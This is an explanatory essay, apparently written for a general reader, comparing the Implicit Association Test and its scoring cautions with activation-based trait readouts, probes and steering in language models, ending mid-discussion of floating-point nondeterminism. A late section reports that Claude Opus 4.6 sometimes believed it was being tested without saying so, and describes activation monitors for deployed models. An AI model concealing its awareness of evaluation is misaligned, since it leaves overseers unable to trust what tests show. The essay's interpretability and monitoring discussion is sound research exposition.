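# Where the comparison between indirect measures of human attitudes and readings of neural network internals breaks down

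## What is indirect measurement, and why compare it with reading a model's activations?

Psychologists measure an attitude or trait indirectly when they infer it from how a person performs a task, without asking the person to report it. The best-known instrument is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task used since 1998 to study attitudes towards race, age and many other things. More recently, researchers who study the internals of large language models have begun doing something that looks similar. They record the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, called activations, and use them to calculate a score for a trait such as altruism, warmth or impulsivity, without needing the model to answer questions about itself.

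Indirect scores turned out to be harder to interpret than many psychologists had hoped, and the field has developed many cautions about them. A language model differs from a human subject in that anyone with a copy of it can record all of its internal activity, change that activity while the model runs, and run as many identical copies as the hardware allows. Because of these differences, each caution might not apply to models, might apply less strongly, or might apply just as much. Judging which requires a fairly exact understanding of both kinds of measurement.

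### Direct and indirect measures

Psychologists call a measure direct, or explicit, when it asks people what they think of something. *Teachers’ Implicit Attitudes Toward Ethnic Minority Students*, a systematic review, describes the two usual formats. On a Likert scale, people mark how strongly they agree with a statement, and on a semantic differential, they place something between two opposed adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". The review also gives the standard criticisms of these measures. People may not know their own attitudes, and on a sensitive subject like race they can tell what the researcher is studying and adjust their answers to what their society approves of, in which case the questionnaire records the social norm. Fazio and Olson (2003), in *Implicit Measures in Social Cognition Research*, trace the demand for other methods to such worries about biased responses.

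Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, call a measure of an attitude direct if the researcher tells people to report the attitude, and indirect, or implicit, if the researcher infers it from a task with some other instruction. In evaluative priming, for example, a face appears shortly before a word, and the person classifies the word as pleasant or unpleasant. The researcher looks at whether people give "pleasant" responses faster after some faces than after others. Greenwald and Lai list eighteen indirect measures. The most common is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). They counted 767 uses of it in articles from 2014 to 2018, about five times as many as for the next most common measure.

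### The IAT, step by step

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring individual differences in implicit cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test with a harmless subject, flowers and insects. A participant sorts words as they appear on a screen by pressing a left or right key. The words belong to two target categories (flower, insect) and two attribute categories (pleasant, unpleasant), usually with four to six words in each. The standard version has seven blocks of trials, which Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, describe as follows.

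| Block | Left key | Right key | Typical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flower | insect | 20 |
| 2 | pleasant | unpleasant | 20 |
| 3 | flower or pleasant | insect or unpleasant | 20 |
| 4 | flower or pleasant | insect or unpleasant | 40 |
| 5 | insect | flower | 30 |
| 6 | insect or pleasant | flower or unpleasant | 20 |
| 7 | insect or pleasant | flower or unpleasant | 40 |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice. The measurement comes from the combined blocks, where each key serves two categories. Someone who associates flowers with pleasant things should find blocks 3 and 4 easy, because flowers and "pleasant" share a key, and should slow down in blocks 6 and 7, where insects and "pleasant" share one. No one asks the participant to evaluate a flower. *Implicit and Explicit Measurement of Work-Related Age Attitudes and Age Stereotypes* explains that in an IAT on older and younger workers, people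 likewise sort the workers by age and other words as positive or negative, but never rate the workers themselves. Because the order of the two pairings can affect the result, half of the participants usually get them in reverse order.

The score, called *D*, is a difference in average response time divided by a standard deviation. Suppose a participant averages 700 milliseconds in block 3 and 900 in block 6, and the standard deviation of all the response times in those two blocks together is 250. The first estimate is then (900 − 700) / 250 = 0.8. If the same participant averages 680 milliseconds in block 4 and 830 in block 7, which are longer blocks, and the standard deviation is also 250, the second estimate is (830 − 680) / 250 = 0.6. *D* is the average of the two estimates, 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for how much each person's response times vary, so a 200-millisecond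 slowdown gives a higher score to someone whose times vary less. Researchers drop any response slower than ten seconds. They also exclude participants if more than a tenth of their responses are faster than 300 milliseconds, because someone that fast is pressing keys without reading.

A *D* of zero means that a person responded equally fast under both pairings, but it is less clear what it means about their attitude. For a test comparing Black and White people, Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz took zero to mean no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the true point of no preference is about half a standard deviation higher, and that the test therefore overstates the share of people with a preference for White people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues reply with a meta-analysis of 36 studies, in which sets of three IAT scores were related to one another as they should be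 if zero does mean no difference.

### Two senses of "implicit"

The name of the test has also caused trouble, because psychologists use "implicit" to mean "indirect" when describing a measure, but something like "automatic" or "unconscious" when describing a mental process or representation. The mental sense grew out of memory research in the 1980s, when indirect tests found traces of experiences that people could not recall, and many psychologists concluded that the tests had found an unconscious form of memory. Greenwald and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s, two influential papers had undermined that inference by arguing that indirect tests don't purely measure unconscious processing, nor direct tests conscious processing. The mental sense still has defenders, including De Houwer and colleagues, who argued in 2009 that "implicit" is best understood as "automatic".

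Greenwald and colleagues prefer the measurement sense of "implicit" because researchers can readily agree on whether a test asked for a report, but have much more trouble agreeing on whether a mental operation was automatic. This reason is even stronger for language models, since there is no settled account of what it would mean for a model to hold an attitude unconsciously, while anyone can check whether a researcher asked the model to rate itself. An implicit measure of a person or a model is therefore only an indirect measure.

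### Activations, and what researchers do with them

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a vector, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download and that is often used in this research, has 28 layers, and each vector holds 3,584 numbers.

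Much of the work on traits starts from the hypothesis that high-level concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that a concept becomes stronger or weaker as activations move along its direction. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) names this hypothesis as the basis of steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to see how its behaviour changes. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic briefly released a version of its model Claude in which researchers had greatly increased the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge whatever it was asked. In ablation, researchers instead remove a component or a direction and look for what stops working. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from the activations without changing them.

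A trait score computed from activations, by whatever route, is an activation readout. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, give a compact recipe for one, following a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Their trait is altruism. They had Claude write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving and helping co-workers, and they put each dilemma to Qwen 2.5-7B behind ten different prefixes, five that promote altruism and five that suppress it. Another model then graded every response from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the prefixes had done their job, with the promoted response at 50 or above and the suppressed one below 50. For each remaining response they averaged the activations over all its tokens. The trait direction at a given layer is the mean activation of the altruistic responses minus the mean activation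 of the non-altruistic ones:

*x* = mean(*P*) − mean(*N*)

Here *P* stands for the activation vectors under trait-promoting prompts and *N* for those under trait-suppressing prompts. Sun and Zhang score a new response by projecting its average activation *a* onto the direction *x*. They multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products, so the score is *s* = *a* · *x*.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that three responses to trait-promoting prompts have the activations (3, 3), (5, 2) and (4, 4), and three responses to trait-suppressing prompts have (0, −1), (2, 0) and (1, −2). The means are (4, 3) and (1, −1), and the trait direction is the difference between them, (3, 4). Its length is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. Many researchers rescale the direction to length one, which here means dividing by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8).

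Now the model answers an ordinary question that has no altruistic or selfish prefix, and the average activation is (2, 1). The readout is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which is hard to interpret by itself. The trait-promoting mean projects to 4.8 and the trait-suppressing mean to −0.2, so 2.0 falls slightly on the selfish side of their midpoint, 2.3. Zero is not the neutral point here, and reading any positive score as altruistic would be a cruder version of the mistake that Blanton suspected in the IAT.

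A second response with the activation (6, −2) would also score 2.0, since 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.0, although it lies well away from (2, 1). Projection keeps only the position along the chosen direction and discards everything at right angles to it, which is one dimension out of two in this toy space and 3,583 out of 3,584 in Qwen.

The same example illustrates two interventions, steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. Adding (3, 4) once moves the activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5) and raises the score from 2.0 to 7.0, above the average for the responses that altruistic prompts produced. Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction, 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8), and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores exactly zero. Both score changes follow from the arithmetic, so only an experiment can show whether the model's behaviour changes too.

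Researchers compute these directions in different ways. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They divided each entry of the difference by its variance within the two sets of responses, so that entries that vary for unrelated reasons count for less. If the first coordinate in the example had four times the variance of the second, the direction would tilt almost entirely towards the second, and the two responses that tied at 2.0 would score about 1.4 and −0.9. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) built directions for 385 trait scales. They had found that the model often would not act out unpleasant traits when given only the trait word, so they added fictional characters to the prompts, telling the model, for instance, that it was a schemer from *Game of Thrones* known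 for cunning. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) contrasted a model's default manner with the average of its activations while it played hundreds of other roles, and used the projection to track the model's persona from one turn of a conversation to the next.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, trained a probe to measure personality on a graded scale instead of between two poles. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality dimensions, in the character of each of 406 fictional people. The model also explained its answers in character. The researchers used these explanations as prompts and recorded the model's activations while it dealt with ten unrelated questions. For each trait and layer, they then used linear regression to find the direction that best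 predicted the questionnaire score. The probe can score the model without a new self-report, but it was trained on questionnaire answers, so this indirect measure depends on a direct one.

### Where the two kinds of measurement meet and part

Researchers read a model's activations for much the same reason that psychologists time key presses. Geng and colleagues cite repeated findings that a model's outputs do not always reflect its internal mechanisms, and conclude that questionnaire answers cannot establish how a model represents personality. A direct measure of a model looks like a direct measure of a person. Martorell and Bianchi ask the model how happy it is right now, from 0 to 9, and compare the answer with their probe's reading. Researchers have long disputed whether an indirect score improves on such a question in people.

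The two scores are also calculated in similar ways. Each is based on the difference between two means, measured under conditions the researcher designed. The researcher also names the trait, through category labels in the IAT and through prompts in the readout. Response times in the IAT and activations at layer 20 of Qwen matter to researchers only as evidence of something else, and psychology ran into difficulty when it tried to infer that something else from the measurements.

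The two methods use the contrast at different points. Each IAT participant completes both pairings, and the score is based on the difference between that participant's response times in the two. With a readout, researchers make the contrast once, when they build the direction, and then project any number of new responses onto it. The validity of a new score therefore depends on whether telling the model to be altruistic produced the same kind of activity as altruism that nobody requested. A response time is also a behaviour, while an activation is a step in the computation that produces behaviour. This makes the readout look closer to the trait itself, which is a good part of its appeal.

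The best-known explanation of why artificial networks should be easier to study than brains is *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Olah mostly had image-recognition networks in mind, but three of the advantages listed in the essay apply directly to measuring traits.

One advantage of studying an artificial network is complete recording. A neuroscientist can record only a limited number of neurons, has limited choice over which ones, and can test only a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, Olah points out, researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without recording noise or fatigue, and can return later to the same neurons and find them unchanged. They can also see every connection and its strength. A psychologist giving the Implicit Association Test (IAT) has even less to work with than the neuroscientist,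 because the test records 190 key presses and only 120 of them count toward the score.

Researchers can also intervene inside a neural network by switching off single neurons, setting them to chosen values or rewriting the connections between them. Olah cites one experiment that removed trees and windows from generated pictures by switching off the relevant neurons, and another that made a game-playing program unable to detect one particular enemy but left its other skills intact. Psychologists who want to change an attitude have to work from outside, with pictures, arguments or training, and may change other things too.

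The last is that everyone can study the same subject. Olah was thinking of collaboration, since laboratories anywhere can examine the same car-detecting neuron in a shared image network. For measuring traits, the more useful consequence is that researchers can repeat a test from the same starting point, whereas a person can take the IAT for the first time only once. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a keynote talk in which Olah returned to the comparison, adds that researchers can freeze and reset a model and run far more tests on it than on any mouse.

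The rest of Olah's list has less to do with traits: image networks repeat identical neurons, so there are fewer to study; researchers can generate the picture that most excites a given neuron; and they avoid most of the ethical burden of animal research.

All of this is about access. An outsider who can reach a model only through a chat window has none of it, which is one reason why the trait studies above use models with downloadable weights. Even with full access, nothing on the list guarantees that a score carrying the label "altruism" measures altruism, and most of what worries psychologists about their own indirect measures is of that kind. Seven cautions from their experience could apply to an activation readout:

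1. The same person can score differently on different occasions, so one reading mixes what lasts with what is passing.
2. Several mental processes contribute to a score, and only some of them have anything to do with the attitude.
3. A score may reflect what people know about the attitudes common in their culture, whether or not they share them.
4. Scores predict actual behaviour only weakly.
5. An intervention that shifts the score may leave the behaviour where it was.
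6. People can fake a score, and taking the test can alter the very thing under test.
7. One score is a poor basis for judging one individual, even where averages over many people are informative.

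## Does seeing every activation show what is being measured?

### What an IAT score mixes together

An IAT score depends on how strongly a person associates two categories and on how they do the task. Some people respond carefully, and others give up accuracy for speed. When flowers and pleasant words share the left key, some participants stop sorting by category and press left for anything nice, which speeds up that pairing and not the other. Psychologists call this recoding, and in the response times it looks like a strong association. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* lists other processes that researchers have identified with formal models, such as suppressing an association or favouring one response, and adds that some of them are unrelated to the object of the attitude.

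The *D* score combines all of this into one number. To separate the parts, psychologists fit a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model in which each response results from a series of hidden processes that succeed or fail with some probability. They count correct and incorrect key presses in each block and estimate the probabilities that best reproduce those counts. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2023) applies two such trees to the race IAT. One, the Quad model, has four processes. An association may become active, the person may work out the correct key, and the person may overcome the association if it conflicts with that key. If no association is active and the person has not worked out the key, they guess.

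*The contributions of positive outgroup and negative ingroup evaluation to implicit bias* describes someone with a pro-White bias taking an Asian/White IAT, in a block where "Asian" and "pleasant" share a key. This person can respond wrongly to an Asian face in three ways. The table shows these for two people, Ann and Ben, using invented probabilities. Ann's association becomes active on 30% of trials, and she works out the correct key on 80%. For Ben, the figures are 10% and 60%. Both overcome a conflicting association half the time, and half of their guesses are right.

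| Route to the wrong key | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Association active, correct key worked out, association not overcome | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03 |
| Association active, correct key not worked out | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| No association, correct key not worked out, wrong guess | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 |

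Ann and Ben make the same number of errors in one pairing, although Ann's association is active three times as often. In the opposite pairing, the association points to the correct key, so only a wrong guess produces an error. Their error rates there differ, at 7% for Ann and 18% for Ben.

This works only if the tree is right. In the other tree that Elder and colleagues used, the process dissociation procedure, people always press the correct key once they have worked it out. This tree also leaves out guessing, so whatever is not accuracy counts as association, and the same key presses can give a different estimate of the association. Neither tree includes recoding. Meissner and Rothermund's ReAL model does, but *The role of recoding in implicit social cognition* explains that they had to add response deadlines and more trials to use it, because people make few errors on an ordinary IAT.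 *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* credits the model with separating associations from recoding, though nobody can observe either process.

### What complete recording settles

Researchers don't have to guess the steps inside a language model, as psychologists do for what happens between seeing a word and pressing a key. The program specifies every operation between the input and the output, and a researcher can save the result of each one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as a causal model whose complete diagram researchers already have, in which each value follows exactly from the values that feed into it.

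But none of the recorded numbers has a label such as "altruism" or "guessing". A trait direction can mix processes as thoroughly as *D* does. If the altruistic responses behind Sun and Zhang's direction were also longer, warmer in tone and more about other people, the direction reflects those differences too.

Recording activations also requires access, and for a closed model the company decides who gets it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed some recent results on the neurons of language models, but regretted that outsiders do not know whether the techniques work on companies' models with secret architectures.

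### Choosing where to look

A researcher with full access must still choose which layer and token to read, and along which direction. When Qwen 2.5-7B writes a 100-token response, its 28 layers produce 2,800 activation vectors. Sun and Zhang averaged over all the tokens in a response, while other researchers read only the last token before the answer.

Such choices can determine how good a readout is. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to a tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Researchers calibrated the old version by giving every token position equal weight, and some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters and, in practice, mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. They tested it on intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, where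 a poor readout is easier to identify than it would be for altruism.

The direction is the hardest choice because there are infinitely many of them. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the altruistic responses had the activations (3, 3), (5, 2) and (4, 4), and the selfish ones had (0, −1), (2, 0) and (1, −2). The difference between the means separates the two groups, but so does either coordinate alone. The first is at least 3 for every altruistic response and at most 2 for every selfish one, and the second is at least 2 for every altruistic response and at most 0 for every selfish one. A new response with the activation (6, −2) would be more altruistic than any of the six by the first coordinate but tied with the most selfish by the second, and the six examples give no reason to prefer either result.

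The problem is worse in real models. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a linear probe can nearly always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test probes on examples held out of training. This exposes a probe trained on random labels, but not one that has learned to detect warmth of tone instead of altruism, if the two also occur together in the test examples.

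### More features than dimensions

Many researchers think that networks represent more features than the activation space has dimensions, where a feature is any property of the text that the network encodes. This is called superposition, and it would make activations even harder to interpret.

Suppose that a network with two-dimensional activations represents altruism along (1, 0) and formality along (0, 1). No direction is left at right angles to both, so if the network also represents charity as a topic, that direction must overlap with at least one of them. Say it is (0.6, 0.8). A response about charity that is neither altruistic nor formal has the activation (0.6, 0.8). So does a response with an altruism of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8 that never mentions charity. The altruism readout is 0.6 for both, and a more precise recording would not distinguish them. Later layers that receive only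 this vector could not distinguish them either.

In theory, a network can tolerate such collisions because few features are active at once. Researchers rely on the same assumption when they train a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each activation as a combination of as few features as possible. In the example, it would choose charity because that takes one feature instead of two, and it would be wrong about the second response.

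Cammarata disputes this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. That evidence included a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and that only 2–4% remain mysterious. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in that study raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *Media Monitor* also mentions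 two critics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Even if Cammarata is right, researchers still have to choose a direction. The neurons in question sit inside each layer, whereas researchers usually look for trait directions in the vector that one layer passes to the next, which many neurons contribute to. Legible neurons would help a researcher find out what feeds into an altruism direction, but the researcher would still have to decide which mixture of neurons should be called altruism.

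### Probing a network that has learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues gave a striking demonstration of how little a successful probe can mean. They took BERT, an older language model, and replaced all of its weights with random numbers, so that it retained nothing from its training. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main axes along which the activations varied were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not seen. (The "dead salmon" of the title comes from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead fish's brain scan found apparent responses to human emotions.)

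The likely reason is that random weights scramble the input without erasing it. The word "awful" therefore leaves much the same trace wherever it occurs, and a probe trained on correct labels can learn to detect that trace. The same can happen with trait probes whenever the prompts contain words that give the trait away.

As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with random versions of itself. If *B* is the number of random networks and *m* is the number on which the probe does at least as well as on the trained one, then the *p*-value is

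*p* = (1 + *m*) / (*B* + 1)

They used 20 random networks. If none of them matches the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, *p* is 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is not significant.

On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. This is not strong evidence that training added nothing, because there were so few random networks and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech did outperform those on random networks in the middle layers, and so, clearly, did probes for the latitude and longitude of places in the final layers of Pythia-160M, another small language model. So the comparison can reject false findings and keep real ones, although Méloux and colleagues call it "a very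 low bar". They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same recorded activations equally well.

### Fourteen models answering as 272 students

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for the structure of human personality inside language models. They used seven questionnaires filled in by 272 Taiwanese university students, on subjects such as empathy, mood, personality and loneliness. The 114 questions form 16 subscales. They showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the other six as that student would, repeating this with each questionnaire in turn. They tested 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were instruct models, trained further to follow instructions.

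The study compares how traits correlate among students and in a model's answers, across the 120 pairs that 16 subscales make. Hsu and colleagues summarised the comparison as a slope. With a slope of 1.5, an extra 0.2 of correlation among the students goes with an extra 0.3 in the model. Small models flattened the human correlations (slopes below 1), and large models exaggerated them (slopes above 1). Part of the exaggeration may not be real, because imprecise questionnaires make human correlations look weaker than they are. After a correction for this, the larger models' slopes were still 1.19 to 1.39. Extending the correction to all 16 subscales brought the slopes below 1, which Hsu and colleagues attributed to subscales with only two questions, whose precision is hard to estimate.

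They then used the activations to build a trait direction for each subscale in the usual way, from prompts with the highest and lowest answers, and checked whether traits that go together in students have similar directions. In Qwen 14B Instruct, the similarities between directions correlated at 0.66 with the human correlations. In the base models, the figure never exceeded 0.14. Yet Qwen 14B Base also exaggerated the human correlations in its answers, with a slope of 1.28, so a model can evidently produce the pattern without directions of this kind, or at least without any that the method finds. The result also depended on the layer. When they read every model at about 60% of its depth, the figure for Qwen 14B Instruct dropped from 0.66 to 0.51.

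Hsu and colleagues also trained probes on nine of the models. Each probe used the activation at the last token before the model's answer to predict the real student's answer, which the prompt did not contain. In Llama 8B Instruct, 78 of 96 subscale-level predictions were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.29. Hsu and colleagues then computed the slope from the probes' predictions, just as they had from the models' answers. The probe slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77, and the behavioural slopes from 0.52 to 1.53. In Llama 1B Instruct, the probe slope was 1.44 and the behavioural slope was 0.53.

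The probing method can produce an exaggerated picture of human personality by itself, so the result may not mean that even a small model holds such a picture inside and loses it before it answers. To see how much of the result came from the probe, Hsu and colleagues ran the analysis without any language model. They generated scores for 272 imaginary students from the human correlations, turned them into long vectors with a random matrix, added noise, and applied the same probing method. A faithful method would have returned a slope of 1. The slope was between 1.03 and 1.11 with weak noise, but rose to between 1.39 and 1.56 with strong noise, which is similar to the slopes for the real models.

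Hsu and colleagues estimated a baseline of this sort for each model and subtracted it from the probe slope. The remainders ranged from −0.09 to 0.66, so in at least one model the probe accounts for all of the apparent exaggeration. The remainders still had a correlation of 0.88 with the behavioural slopes. The correction is rough because the estimate of each model's noise came from a different analysis.

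Rounding made an even bigger difference. The models answered in whole numbers, whereas the probes could predict fractional values such as 3.4. When Hsu and colleagues rounded the predictions, the average probe slope fell from 1.60 to 0.71, below the behavioural average of 1.01. Whether a model's internals look more exaggerated than its answers therefore depends on rounding, which has nothing to do with personality.

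The probes picked up information about individual students from the activations. When Hsu and colleagues shuffled which activation belonged to which student, the slope for Llama 8B Instruct fell from 1.70 to 0.25.

### Decodable and used

Information in the activations may still have no effect on the network's answer. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the second tracks altruism perfectly, and the next step in the network computes 2 × the first coordinate + 0 × the second. A probe can decode altruism from the second coordinate, even though that coordinate has no effect on what the network computes next. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and others, which found that probes can extract properties that a model encodes from its input but never uses.

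In the study of students, the prompt contains a student's answers to one questionnaire, which the model can copy into its activations. In a separate check with 243 invented personality profiles, Hsu and colleagues could recover the traits they had written into the prompt from the activations almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.996. A probe trained on real students can learn that lonely students tend to be less satisfied with their lives, and apply this to the copied loneliness answers, even if the model has not made that inference. One could check whether the probe is doing this by fitting the same regression directly to the answers in the prompt and seeing how much the activations add. Hsu and colleagues say only that the information is decodable, and do not claim that the directions they measured produce the answers.

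Tests with shuffled labels, random networks and artificial data can expose a probe that succeeds for the wrong reasons, but they don't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. To learn that, researchers have to trace the information into later parts of the network. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image network that seemed to spread its representation of cars over a set of neurons for dogs. They thought this stored the car where later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata has since looked again and reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Goel, Kauvar and Turner took a similar approach to language models in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, and found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. A psychologist has no comparable way to check whether anything in a participant's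 mind uses an association.

### Testing the candidates

The best reply to the worry about too many directions is that a researcher can write down the candidates, compute all of them from the same recordings, and look for responses on which they disagree, as the two coordinates did about (6, −2). Human graders or further experiments can then determine which candidate got those responses right. Méloux and colleagues argue that once researchers have fixed the questions they want answered, the kinds of explanation they will accept and the way they count errors, the best explanation is a matter of fact, although several may tie unless the questions are searching enough. Psychologists can compare the Quad model with ReAL in a similar way, but only by how well each fits the key presses.

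The list will contain only what researchers have thought of. A newer method partly avoids this by translating activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The two copies learn together and receive a higher reward for a more accurate reconstruction. Researchers don't have to name a trait or choose a direction in advance. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, such descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

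The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and does not directly reward true ones. A description could be fluent and useful to the second copy but still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with independent methods. They also released trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can repeat the work on those models. Checking the readings of Claude would require access to Claude's activations.

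Anthropic has since moved further in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them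 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

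## Are activations free of noise, and does that make a readout reliable?

A monitor based on activations must give much the same score each time someone repeats the measurement. The IAT has a poor record on repeatability, while a model's activations look ideal because a researcher can record them again from exactly the same starting point.

### The IAT's record

Psychologists first assumed that implicit measures reflected durable associations stored in memory, as Elder and colleagues recall, so they expected each person's scores to stay fairly stable. Greenwald and Lai pooled 58 studies that tested the same people twice and found an average correlation of .50 between the first and second IAT scores, a measure called test-retest reliability. Internal consistency, which is how well the parts of a single test agree with one another, averaged .80 in 257 studies. Evaluative priming, the task with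 faces and words, had lower test-retest reliability (.26) and lower internal consistency (.53).

Greenwald and colleagues read the two IAT figures as shares of the variance in a single score. About 80% of the variance is systematic, and the other 20% is random noise. Only 50% carries over to another occasion, so 30% is systematic on the day but gone by the next test. That 30% comes from something that pushes all the day's trials in the same direction, perhaps the person's mood or a way of pressing the keys. Gradual attitude change probably doesn't explain it, because tests far apart agreed about as well as tests within two days of each other.

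Even the 50% that lasts may not all be attitude. Greenwald and Lai point out that it includes any other stable trait that affects the score. For example, someone who always presses the keys carefully will do so again next month.

For a single person, the consequences are severe. The established gauge of how precise one person's score is, the standard error of measurement, makes this plain. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, give it as

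SD × √(1 − reliability)

where SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. If that is 0.4 and the reliability is .50, the standard error is 0.28, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far on either side, or 0.55. Someone with a *D* of 0.4 could then have a true score anywhere from −0.15 to 0.95. The website where most people take the IAT used to call scores from 0.35 a moderate bias and scores from 0.65 a strong one, so this person's interval runs from no bias at all to a strong one. The site has since stopped giving such verdicts. Cummins and Hussey object that the formula assumes equal precision for everyone, which is rarely true. In their own analysis, they instead estimated a separate interval for each person by repeatedly resampling that person's responses.

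### What perfect reliability would buy

Random error in a measure also hides its relationship with behaviour. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of measure × reliability of criterion)

The criterion is what the researcher wants to predict, such as how often someone helps a colleague. The true *r* is the correlation they would find between the predictor and the criterion if they could measure both without random error.

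Suppose the true correlation is .40 and the reliability of the criterion is .70. With an IAT whose reliability is .50, the expected observed correlation is .40 × √(.50 × .70), or about .24. With a perfectly reliable activation readout, it is .40 × √(1 × .70), or about .33. This improvement is worthwhile because the readout would account for about 11% of the variance in behaviour instead of 6%.

If the true correlation is only .10, the figures are .06 and .08. Greater reliability cannot raise the observed correlation above the true one, so a readout of something that barely affects behaviour will predict behaviour badly however precisely researchers measure it. A readout that mostly reflects the length of a response could have a reliability of 1 and still be useless as a measure of altruism.

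Psychologists can also correct for random error statistically. In *Implicit attitude measures* (2001), people took three implicit measures of racial attitudes on four occasions, two weeks apart. Correcting for inconsistency within each test made the scores look more stable over time. The correction improves the estimate of how strongly attitudes on two occasions are related across a group, but it doesn't make any individual's score more precise.

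### Why identical runs can differ

A saved activation is exactly the number the model used, so recording it adds no noise. But the model may compute a slightly different number the next time it processes the same text.

The reason is that computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which rounds them to a limited number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

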